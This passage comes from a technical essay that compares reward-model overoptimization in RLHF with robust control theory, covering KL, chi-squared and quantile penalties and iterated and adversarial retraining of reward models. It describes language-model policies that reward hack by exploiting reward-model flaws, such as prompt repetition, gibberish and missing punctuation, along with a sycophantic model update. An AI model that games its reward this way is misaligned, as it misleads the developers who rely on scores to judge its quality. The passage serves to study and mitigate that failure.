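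OpenAI hasn't published reward curves or KL divergences for the update, so outsiders can't tell whether the model's true quality peaked partway through training. OpenAI's account suggests that the proxy got worse, rather than that the model was optimized for longer against the same proxy. An optimization margin based on a fixed reward model would not have protected against this, because changing the mix of rewards produces a new curve of true quality with a new peak.

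The checks before launch had much the same bias as the reward. The A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to please users in the moment was bound to do well on them. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. The expert testers were the most independent check available, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the users' approval. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking launches based on judgments like theirs, even when the A/B tests look good.

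## Penalizing distance from the reference policy

The KL penalty, with weight $\beta$, restrains a policy much as a penalty on control effort restrains a controller. In Doyle's counterexample, no control penalty is large enough to make the LQG controller robust, because the plant is unstable and the controller has to keep acting on its estimate. Reward training, however, can safely leave the policy unchanged. As $\beta$ grows, the policy returns to the reference policy, and the reward model's errors stop mattering. At lower values of $\beta$, how well the penalty protects the policy depends on what kind of errors the reward model makes.

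### A floor under the true reward

Let $\Delta=r-r^*$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates a response. For any function $f$ of the response, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{f}\big].$$

To prove it, take the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^f$ and write out the KL divergence of $\pi$ from it. The result is the right side minus the left, and a KL divergence is never negative. Now set $f=\Delta/\beta$, multiply by $\beta$, and subtract the average overrating from the average score:

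$$J^*(\pi)\;\ge\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big].$$

The expression in large parentheses is the training objective. The last term depends on the reward model's errors and on $\beta$, but not on the policy. So maximizing the penalized score also maximizes a lower bound on the true reward.

The last term is the amount by which the reward model's errors lower the floor. Suppose the reward model is right about everything except one flawed answer, which the reference policy gives once in a million tries. At $\beta=0.1$, overrating that answer by 1 lowers the floor by only 0.002, but overrating it by 2 lowers the floor by 0.62. The effect starts to grow quickly near an overrating of $\beta\ln(10^6)=1.38$. This is also the KL penalty for giving the flawed answer every time, since raising a one-in-a-million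 answer to certainty takes 13.8 nats. If the overrating is well below 1.38, the policy gains almost nothing from the flaw. Above 1.38, each further unit of overrating lowers the floor by almost a full unit. Halving $\beta$ halves this penalty, and an overrating of 1 then lowers the floor by 0.31.

The earlier example with three kinds of answer shows how conservative the floor is. In that example, one answer in a million is worth −1 but scores 2.

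| $\beta$ | Penalized score | Cost of the error | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 0.183 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 0.154 | 0.65 | 0.87 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.62 | −0.83 | 0.64 |

The reference policy scores 0.10, so the inequality guarantees a gain only while $\beta$ is above 0.183. The actual policy is still improving at that point, and it doesn't lose its gain until $\beta$ falls to 0.088. The inequality is exact only when the errors alone determine how the policy moves. Here most of the movement is toward good answers, and the penalty counts that movement too.

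The floor also gives a reward-error margin. We measure the size of an error by the cost term, after subtracting the error's average over the reference policy's responses. The optimal policy is no worse than the reference policy for any error smaller than the policy's penalized gain in score, so this gain is the margin. The margin can't be higher, because if all responses were really worth the same, the error would be exactly this size and the policy would gain nothing. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.154 raises the margin from 0.36 to 0.55, but it also raises the measured size of the same flaw from 0.04 to 0.87.

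### The penalty as a game

The KL penalty also has an interpretation as a game, which Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out in detail. The policy chooses its responses, and an imaginary adversary then lowers the rewards by $\Delta$. The adversary may choose any $\Delta$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\le 1,$$

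so it can cut some rewards only if it raises others. The most it can take from the policy is exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Maximizing the penalized score is therefore the same as maximizing the true reward in the worst case that the constraint allows.

That worst case is $\Delta=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which lowers the reward of every response the policy has made more likely and raises the others. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate it with two actions that score 1.1 and 0.8 and a reference policy that picks each half the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy picks the better action 95 percent of the time. The adversary lowers that action's reward by 0.064 and raises the other's by 0.236, which leaves both worth 1.036. At $\beta=10$, the policy picks the better action 51 percent of the time. The adversary lowers its reward by 0.149, which leaves both worth 0.951,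 so the stronger penalty protects against a larger cut but guarantees a lower reward.

The two actions end up equal in both cases, and the same happens with any number of responses. In the worst case for an optimal policy, every difference between scores is an error.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a similar result for training that rewards randomness. Its example is a robot that pushes a puck to a goal. Standard training produced a single route, which almost always hit an obstacle added after training. A policy trained with an entropy bonus used many routes, and some of them still reached the goal. Eysenbach and Levine note that the protection appears only when the bonus is fairly large.

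Their analysis seemed to imply that a policy trained with an entropy bonus isn't even robust to the reward it was trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues trace this to a constant, which is the only difference between an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward a uniform policy. The constant doesn't change the resulting policy, but it makes the entropy objective higher than the reward the policy earns, so even the unchanged reward falls short of the value the objective is meant to guarantee. With the KL penalty, the unchanged reward always meets the guarantee.

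The penalty's formula determines which errors the game covers, rather than any study of where reward models go wrong. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of possible reward functions, there is a single reward function for which entropy-regularized training produces the best worst-case policy. But the proof builds that reward from the logarithm of this robust policy, so a developer would have to solve the robust problem first. The direct way to cover a chosen set of errors is to write down an explicit ambiguity set and optimize against it.

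### Risk-sensitive and H-infinity control

Control engineers use the same mathematics in risk-sensitive control. Instead of the average of a cost $C$, the designer minimizes

$$\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big],$$

which gives bad outcomes more weight as $\theta$ grows. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, this is the highest average cost an adversary can achieve by changing the distribution of the disturbances, after paying $1/\theta$ per nat for the change. When the disturbances are Gaussian, adding a signal to them costs nats in proportion to the signal's energy. The adversary is then trading disturbance energy for error energy at a fixed price, and H-infinity design is built on this trade. Keith Glover and Doyle worked out the connection in 1988.

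Let $w$ be a single random disturbance, normal with variance 1. If the system amplifies it by $g$ and the cost is $C = g^2w^2/2$, the average of $e^{\theta C}$ is finite only if $|g|<1/\sqrt\theta$. For a system running over time, the same condition applies at every frequency, so a finite risk-sensitive cost means the H-infinity norm is below $1/\sqrt\theta$. As $\theta$ falls to zero, the design becomes ordinary LQG.

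In reward training, the KL divergence penalizes movement by the policy instead of the adversary. The guarantees also differ. Eysenbach and Levine note that traditional robust control aims to keep a system stable, whatever the reward, whereas robust reinforcement learning concerns how much reward a policy earns under changed conditions. But both calculations depend on the average of an exponential, which can be infinite.

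### Heavy-tailed errors

The overrating term grows at a rate that depends on how often the reference policy produces badly overrated responses. If the overrating is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the term is $\sigma^2/2\beta$, which is finite at every $\beta$. If true quality is also normal and independent of the error, the floor is half of the policy's actual gain. If the overrating instead follows an exponential distribution with mean $b$, the term is $-\beta\ln(1-b/\beta)$, which becomes infinite when $\beta$ falls to $b$. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that large values are more common than any exponential allows, the term is infinite at every $\beta$ and the floor no longer guarantees any gain.

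Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the scores of a reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, then for any target score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. In that case, even a tighter inequality couldn't bound the expected score using KL divergence alone.

The construction raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for a fixed $c$. These responses score at least $t$, so they add at least about $c$ to the average. If the reference policy scores above $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, and $c=10$, then setting $t=1{,}000$ raises the probability of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent. The average score rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats. With $t$ at a million, the average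 still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the probability of a score above $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, the divergence would stay near 10 nats however high the threshold.

Such a policy writes almost exactly like the reference policy but, on rare occasions, produces a response that the preference model vastly overrates. If true quality isn't heavy-tailed, all the gain in score is error, and true quality is no better than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They acknowledge that many other policies also have a high penalized score, so training might not find this one. They think training is more likely to find it when developers keep adjusting $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence at a target. Once the score is high, the policy can raise it further with the least added divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting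 the quality of ordinary responses decline.

To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, they tested two open ones, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens had heavy tails, but random tokens are a less realistic starting point than a chat model's writing.

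Sampling gives little information about extremely rare responses, so they also searched for high-scoring text with a method designed for finding jailbreaks. The highest-scoring text they found scored only about 2.6 above Llama's average, and Llama would produce it with a probability of roughly $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced this text 1 percent of the time would move 13.35 nats from Llama and raise its average score by 0.026. Best-of-N would need about 1.7 million samples per prompt to move as far. So for Starling, this kind of exploit raises the score too little to justify moving that far from Llama. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

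Light tails alone don't prevent overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ raises true quality without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the error depends on quality. In one of their examples, true quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores responses exactly, except that it adds light-tailed noise with mean zero to those within one standard deviation of average. Extreme scores still come almost entirely from these middling responses, because only they can be overrated.

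Capping the reward model's score removes the infinite loss in most cases, but the cap can create new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would learn to ignore its largest gains and losses. A cap also doesn't help with the moderate flaw in the first example, which lowers the guarantee by 0.62 with an overrating of only 2.

The usual implementation weakens the penalty further. Training estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses, and Tang and colleagues note that developers often clip the log of the probability ratio to keep rare samples from destabilizing the estimate. They show that the resulting error doesn't shrink with more data. With a clip at 5, making the one-in-a-million answer certain adds 5 nats to the estimated divergence instead of 13.8. At $\beta=0.1$, a score advantage of 0.5 is then enough to offset the penalty, instead of 1.38.

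### Chi-squared penalties

A developer who knows the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses can penalize the $\chi^2$ divergence, which suits that measure of error. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and $1+\chi^2$ is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If a policy raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 1 percent, that answer adds about 0.09 to the KL divergence but 100 to $\chi^2$.

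Laidlaw and colleagues derive the penalty from the correlation $\rho$ between score and true reward on the reference policy's behavior. Let $G$ be the policy's gain in average score, $G^*$ its gain in true reward, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{r^*}$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Then

$$\frac{G^*}{\sigma_{r^*}}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{G}{\sigma_r}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

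To maximize this floor, the developer subtracts $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the score, with $\lambda=\sigma_r\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.99995 and $\lambda$ is 0.003. The resulting policy gives the odd answer 0.1 percent of the time and earns a true reward of 0.998. The best KL-penalized policy, at $\beta=0.154$, earns 0.97.

This result depends on knowing the error. A sample of 10,000 labeled responses has only a 1 percent chance of including the odd answer. If the sample misses it, the reward model looks perfect and the formula sets $\lambda$ to zero. Even with a quarter of the correct $\lambda$, the optimal policy gives the odd answer every time and earns −1.

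Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the idea when choosing among sampled responses. They penalize $\chi^2$ itself instead of its square root, and the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\;\frac{r(y)-\tau}{\beta}\right\},$$

where the threshold $\tau$ makes the probabilities add to one. A response's probability rises in a straight line with its score, not exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and 2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, no response can become more than 21 times as likely, whereas the KL-penalized formula allows factors in the hundreds of millions.

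To sample from this policy, their algorithm draws $N$ responses and uses them to estimate the threshold. It then goes through responses one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A larger $N$ only brings the output closer to the intended policy. In best-of-N, using more computation also means optimizing harder, because $N$ controls both.

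Huang and colleagues compare how far best-of-N and the $\chi^2$ method fall short of a chosen good policy, given the reward model's root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$. They construct cases in which best-of-N's shortfall grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. Even at the best $N$, its worst-case shortfall is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the $\chi^2$ method achieves order $\varepsilon$, which no method can beat. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. They also cite an earlier proof that a KL penalty can fail to achieve the order-$\varepsilon$ rate at every $\beta$.

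The experiments favor $\chi^2$ less clearly than the theory does. Huang and colleagues tested the methods on math and science questions, with up to 8,192 samples. For the small model Phi-3-Mini on grade-school math, the weakest of four reward models made best-of-N 5.6 percent less accurate than the model alone, while the $\chi^2$ method was 0.9 percent more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-N did better, improving accuracy by 13.1 percent compared with 12.4 percent for $\chi^2$. Many of the differences weren't statistically significant, and the $\chi^2$ results used the best $\beta$ for each task. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong grading suits best-of-N, because the best policy then doesn't need to favor some correct answers heavily over others.

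The difference between the $\chi^2$ and KL penalties was also small in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment. With the best setting for each penalty, median true reward was 16.94 with $\chi^2$ and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. Results for the KL runs varied by 0.27 between random seeds. Adding either penalty made far more difference than the choice between them, since without a penalty, true reward ended up well below that of the base policy.

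In the other environments, it mattered more whether the distance was measured on individual actions or on the states and actions the policy reached. In the insulin simulator, penalizing changes in each dosing decision never improved on the base policy. A slightly lower dose is a small change each time, but over many doses it leads to dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing changes in how often the policy reached each combination of glucose state and dose raised true reward from −72,600 to −47,600 with $\chi^2$ and −48,900 with KL. The two ways of measuring distance are the same for a chatbot that gives one response, but they differ for an agent whose actions change what it faces next.

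### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) goes further and limits the largest probability ratio. It ranks the reference policy's responses by score and samples from the top fraction $q$ in proportion to their original probabilities. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, Taylor was looking for an alternative to agents that pursue an incomplete goal to its extreme. Her example is an agent that trades stocks for profit without regard for whether it causes a market crash.

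A quantilizer makes no response more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. So if responses can do hidden harm, measured by a quantity that is never negative, the quantilizer's average harm is at most $1/q$ times the reference policy's. Picking from the top tenth can multiply the average harm by at most 10, and from the top hundredth by at most 100. The bound holds even if we don't know which responses are harmful or how harmful they are. In the three-answer example, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ gives the odd answer once in 100,000 tries and earns a true reward of 0.99998.

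If the reference policy's average hidden cost is at most $k$, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its average score minus $k/q$. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorem that this is the best possible guarantee when the designer knows only that bound on the cost.

Best-of-N has a similar limit. Its rank density, $Nu^{N-1}$, never exceeds $N$, so best-of-10 also multiplies any average harm by at most 10. But a quantilizer with the same limit selects responses with an average rank of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for best-of-10. A quantilizer is also easy to approximate by drawing many responses and picking one at random from the top-scoring tenth. Training a model to behave this way is harder, and a reply in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem.

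The bound fails if the hidden part of the reward has no upper limit, because a quantilizer might then give up responses that score modestly but are very valuable. Carey proves that when hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only imitating the reference policy has a guarantee. The bound also weakens quickly over repeated choices. Ten separate picks from the top tenth can make a sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the reference policy, so a quantilizer has to rank whole plans instead of single steps.

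Carey tested quantilizers in three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot that should have hopped forward was scored on how far it leaned forward. In another, a pinball player could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations and had higher true rewards than full optimizers in all three games. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, where it used the top 1 percent of demonstrations. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only game whose hidden reward met the theorem's conditions, but Carey had only 380 pinball demonstrations, so the top tenth was 38 games. The theorem describes exact sampling from the top fraction, which a network trained on so few examples may not do.

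### The price of caution

These penalties all depend on how likely a response was under the reference policy, so they cannot distinguish a rare good response from a rare bad one. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model correctly scores the solution 1 and everything else 0. Optimizing with a KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$ raises the success rate to 69 percent, compared with 0.11 percent for Huang and colleagues' $\chi^2$ penalty at the same $\beta$ and 0.1 percent for a quantilizer with $q=0.1$. The percentages are the same if the rare answer is flawed and the reward model wrongly scores it 1, so weakening the penalty makes both kinds of answer more common.

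Huang and colleagues' bound shows the same loss. Compared with a policy that always gives the one-in-10,000 solution, their method has a worst-case shortfall of order $100\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon$ has to be well below 0.01 for the bound to be informative. Huang and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing among samples has a better worst case, so this part of the loss comes from the reward model's error and the rarity of good answers.

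Laidlaw and colleagues could directly measure how much improvement the penalty prevents, because their simulators also let them train a policy on the true reward. The best penalized policy achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and insulin simulators, but only about 21 percent in a simulator of pandemic restrictions. The penalty can also greatly limit improvement in language models. In Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing runs, weakening the KL penalty by a factor of 50 tripled the peak rating.

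These figures for lost improvement come from experiments in which researchers could measure the true reward and pick the penalty that worked best. A developer who has only the reward model's scores can't tell whether a stronger penalty is preventing harm or preventing improvement. To find out, the developer needs judgments of the responses the optimized policy now gives.

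## Retraining the estimator on what the optimizer does

A penalty keeps the policy near the responses that its reward model can score reliably. The alternative is to improve the reward model on the responses the policy is moving toward. Control engineers did something similar after Doyle's counterexample by keeping the regulator and redesigning the filter.

### Loop transfer recovery

Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, gave a procedure that brings an LQG controller's loop transfer function as close as desired to that of a regulator that measures every state, which restores the regulator's margins. Engineers call the procedure loop transfer recovery, and in 1981 Doyle and Stein extended it to plants with several inputs and outputs. Noll, in *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)*, traces the idea to a 1969 paper by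 Kwakernaak.

The engineer designs the Kalman filter for strong fictitious noise at the plant's input, as Skogestad did. The filter then relies less on the model's prediction of a command's effect and more on the measurements, so a wrong input gain does less damage.

Doyle's two-state plant shows the effect exactly. Suppose the plant's input gain is $m$ times what the filter assumes, and hold the command constant at 1. The filter's estimate of $x_1+x_2$ then settles at an error of $(m-1)c$, where $c$ depends on the filter. The true value of $x_1+x_2$ settles at zero, so the regulator, which multiplies the estimated sum by $f$, responds only to the error. If $(m-1)cf=1$, the error produces exactly the command that causes it, and the loop is at the edge of instability. The upper gain limit is therefore

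$$m=1+\frac{1}{cf}.$$

With Doyle's noise, which pushes both states equally, $c$ equals the filter gain $d$ and grows with the assumed noise intensity $\sigma$. With noise only at the input, solving the filter's Riccati equation gives

$$c=\frac{2+\sqrt{2+2\sqrt{1+\sigma}}}{\sqrt{1+\sigma}},$$

which falls toward zero as $\sigma$ grows. The table uses $q=1$ and supposes that the real input noise has intensity 1, whatever the designer assumes.

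| Assumed input noise $\sigma$ | Error $c$ | Upper gain limit | Average cost, relative to the best LQG design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.97 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| $10^4$ | 0.16 | 2.46 | 26 |
| $10^6$ | 0.047 | 6.05 | 560 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.0014 | 167 | 15 million |

The cost rises because a filter that follows the measurements closely also follows the sensor noise. At $\sigma=10^6$, the typical error in the estimate of $x_2$ is 111, compared with 3.2 for the best filter. Tolerating a doubling of the gain raises the cost to about 12 times its minimum. Noll describes the same loss for loop transfer recovery in general and proposes first using recovery to find out how much robustness is attainable, then searching for the controller with the lowest original cost that is at least that robust. This search is harder because the separation principle no longer applies and the controller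 can't be found by solving Riccati equations.

### When recovery is impossible

The fictitious noise has to enter where the model error acts, so stronger noise of Doyle's kind doesn't help. Recovery at the plant's input also doesn't guarantee robustness to sensor errors. For those, a mirror-image procedure keeps the filter fixed and lowers the penalty on control effort. The lecture slides *LQG/Loop Transfer Recovery (LTR)* state the theorem in that form.

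Both versions need a plant with as many outputs as inputs and no zeros in the right half-plane. A single such zero makes a plant respond in the wrong direction at first. The course slides *LTR General Concepts* explain that the requirement exists because recovery relies on an inverse of the plant. As the assumed noise grows, the filter comes closer to inverting the plant, inferring its input from the measurements. If the plant has a right-half-plane zero, its inverse is unstable, and the filter can't approach it because a Kalman filter is always stable. Zhang and Freudenberg (1990), in *Loop transfer recovery for nonminimum phase plants*, derived formulas for what the loop approaches instead.

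Digital controllers can have a further problem, which Niemann and Søgaard-Andersen explain in *New Results in Discrete-Time Loop Transfer Recovery*. If the filter predicts the current state only from earlier measurements, raising the noise never makes the loop fully match the regulator's. The designer has to look for another way to get exact recovery.

### Varying the plant during training

A controller trained by trial and error can lose its margins too. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) took a digital version of Doyle's plant and searched for a controller without using the plant's equations to design it. They tried 100,000 random settings of a four-parameter controller that received only the noisy measurement, and kept the one with the lowest average cost. It was nearly the same as the optimal LQG controller, with a cost 8 percent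 higher. The LQG controller became unstable if the plant's gain rose by 0.07 percent, and the trained controller if it rose by 0.59 percent.

Adding more process noise during training made the margins smaller in this example. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the controller's command by a random factor, drawn anew for each trial from a range such as 0.7 to 1.3. This changes the effect of every command, as a wrong gain would, while process noise is added to the plant regardless of the command. A controller that goes unstable anywhere in the range scores very badly on average, so the search avoids it.

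Venkataraman and Seiler tested ranges of up to 50 percent either way and repeated each search 100 times. Wider ranges gave larger margins and higher costs. The same happened with a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, even though the trained controllers there were too simple to include the LQG optimum. The LQG controller uses only earlier measurements, the case in which the usual recovery procedure falls short. They had no theorem for their method and left the theory to future work.

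### Labeling what the policy writes

For a reward model, the counterpart of fictitious input noise is training data from the region where optimization pushes the policy. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, even 10,000 labels on the reference policy's answers would probably miss the odd kind that the reward model overrates. The policy trained at $\beta=0.154$, where true reward peaks, gives that kind of answer about once in 150 tries, and the policy trained at $\beta=0.08$ gives it 73 percent of the time. A few hundred labels on the first policy's answers would therefore probably expose the flaw before it does much harm.

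Tang and colleagues' bound on the average reward error is also a reason to label the optimized policy's outputs. Its amplification factor, $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, was 728 for the policy at $\beta=0.08$ when the data came from the reference policy, but it is 1 when the data come from the policy itself.

This is about as close as retraining gets to the recovery theorem. The bound covers the policy that generated the labeled responses, but the developer then trains a new policy against the new reward model, and the new policy's responses are distributed differently. Loop transfer recovery doesn't have this problem because the error in the input gain stays in the same place whichever filter the engineer chooses. It also needs no new measurements, since the engineer changes only an assumption.

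Retraining also lets the policy affect which errors its reward model has. Suppose a reward model has two flaws, and the developer always trains it only on the latest policy's responses. The policy exploits the first flaw, and the new labels correct it. The next policy exploits the second flaw, so the following dataset may contain nothing about the first, which can then return. Keeping all the old data prevents this. If $k$ policies have each contributed an equal share of the data, none of them can give a response more than $k$ times as often as it appears in the data. The factor in the bound is therefore at most $\sqrt k$ for each of these policies, or 2 after four rounds.

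### Four rounds of preference collection

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested these choices in simulation. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their main reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model provided both the preference labels and the true reward. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the large model labeled them. They trained a new reward model on those labels, then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds.

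In the first round, true reward collapsed and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence if each round's policy restarted from the original model. Training the estimator on all the data collected so far gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

Part of that advantage comes from having more data. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first-round model, which had the same amount of data. So the reward model's performance depends on which policy writes the responses, as well as how many the developer labels.

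Retraining widened the optimization margin but did not remove the limit. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. When Wolf and colleagues compared the score distributions of the reward model and the large model, they found that the two moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, once the policy had gone past the responses in the training data.

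A better reward model didn't always fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of starting again, its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's responses had become too uniform for it to find better ones. Starting from a blend of earlier policies worked better but still didn't recover the worst runs. In LQG control, replacing the filter is enough to restore the margins, but a developer who replaces the reward model may also have to discard the policy.

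### Updating after every batch

The policy moves less between corrections when rounds are shorter. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the policy and its reward model after every 64 comparisons. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a separate reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that ordinary RLHF reached with 200,000, all collected from the original policy.

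The comparison was fair to ordinary RLHF because Asghari and colleagues kept its checkpoint with the highest win rate on test prompts, so its result didn't include any decline from training too long. But fresh data account for only part of the tenfold saving, because the best method also chose which two of 16 responses to label for each prompt. It picked the pair whose outcome a set of small reward models disagreed about most. The projected thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is extrapolated from fitted curves.

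Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, despite frequent updates. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response, so that the policy update pushed good responses up slightly harder than it pushed bad ones down. The constant doesn't change how the reward model learns, which suggests that an outdated reward model wasn't the main cause of the collapse.

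### Searching for the flaws first

A developer can also look for a reward model's flaws before training the policy. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate policy to attack the reward model. The attacker earned reward for responses that the target model scored above the original policy's average and a second reward model scored very low. They counted an attack as successful if the target scored the attacker's response above an ordinary one and a judge disagreed. The table compares attacks on three leading reward models with responses from policies that had trained for too long.

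| Reward model attacked | Trained attacker, human judges | Trained attacker, Llama 405B as judge | Overtrained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 82% | 18% |

Each model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others.

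To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 successful attacks with ordinary responses, marked the ordinary ones as preferred, and retrained the model from scratch. This required no human labeling. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained against the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the usual way. In a test with a gold reward model, however, the best true reward at any point in training rose only slightly. The repair therefore mostly widened the optimization margin, giving developers more time to stop training.

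The whole process took about three times the computation of ordinary RLHF, and using many more than 1,000 attack examples made the final policies worse. The attacker also misses any flaw that both reward models share. It stopped succeeding after two rounds, which shows that the new model resists this attacker, but another search might still succeed. This result is therefore weaker than a gain margin, which covers every gain in its range.

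*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports similar results from a combination of attack methods. With adversarially trained reward models, Llama policies moved less per token from the reference policy, and a language model judge preferred their answers. In one comparison, the judge chose the trained policy 58 percent of the time and the original model 37 percent. Stronger adversarial training reduced the movement further but didn't significantly change the judge's preferences. Less movement alone would be weak evidence, since a reward model that scores every response nearly the same would also keep the policy close to its starting point.

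### Retraining without new labels

Human labels are expensive, so some methods update the reward model using only its own scores. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. After each training step, they treat the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as the winner and loser of a comparison, and update a small part of the reward model on these comparisons.

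This improved results in tests by Huang, Xia and colleagues. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3 percent to 77.4 percent when it was trained with one policy and 78.6 percent with another. The length-corrected win rate of a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters rose from 28.4 to 34.5 percent. When they replaced the activations with random noise, the win rate was 25.4 percent, so the activations carry useful information.

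But the method can't learn that a top-scoring response is bad. In the three-answer example, the odd answer scores highest, so each time it appears, the update marks it as the winner and raises its score. A Kalman filter would fail in much the same way if it replaced each measurement with its own prediction. The correction would always be zero, so the estimate would repeat the model's errors. The higher accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't rule out this failure, because those comparisons may not include the responses that the policy learned to exploit.

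*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also improves its reward model using groups of the policy's own responses, without outside labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that purely self-generated rewards often fail and that human preference data remain necessary. It warns that a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other may settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

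A second model can supply some of the missing information. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model reads the policy's responses during training and writes descriptions of any new reward hacking it finds. A judge checks later responses against these descriptions, and a match lowers the training reward. The method drops a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it. This keeps the list short, but a policy that stopped a behavior because of a penalty may start again when the penalty is gone. Wolf and colleagues' results with old preference data suggest keeping at least some of the old penalties.

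### Does a weak reward model cost only labels?

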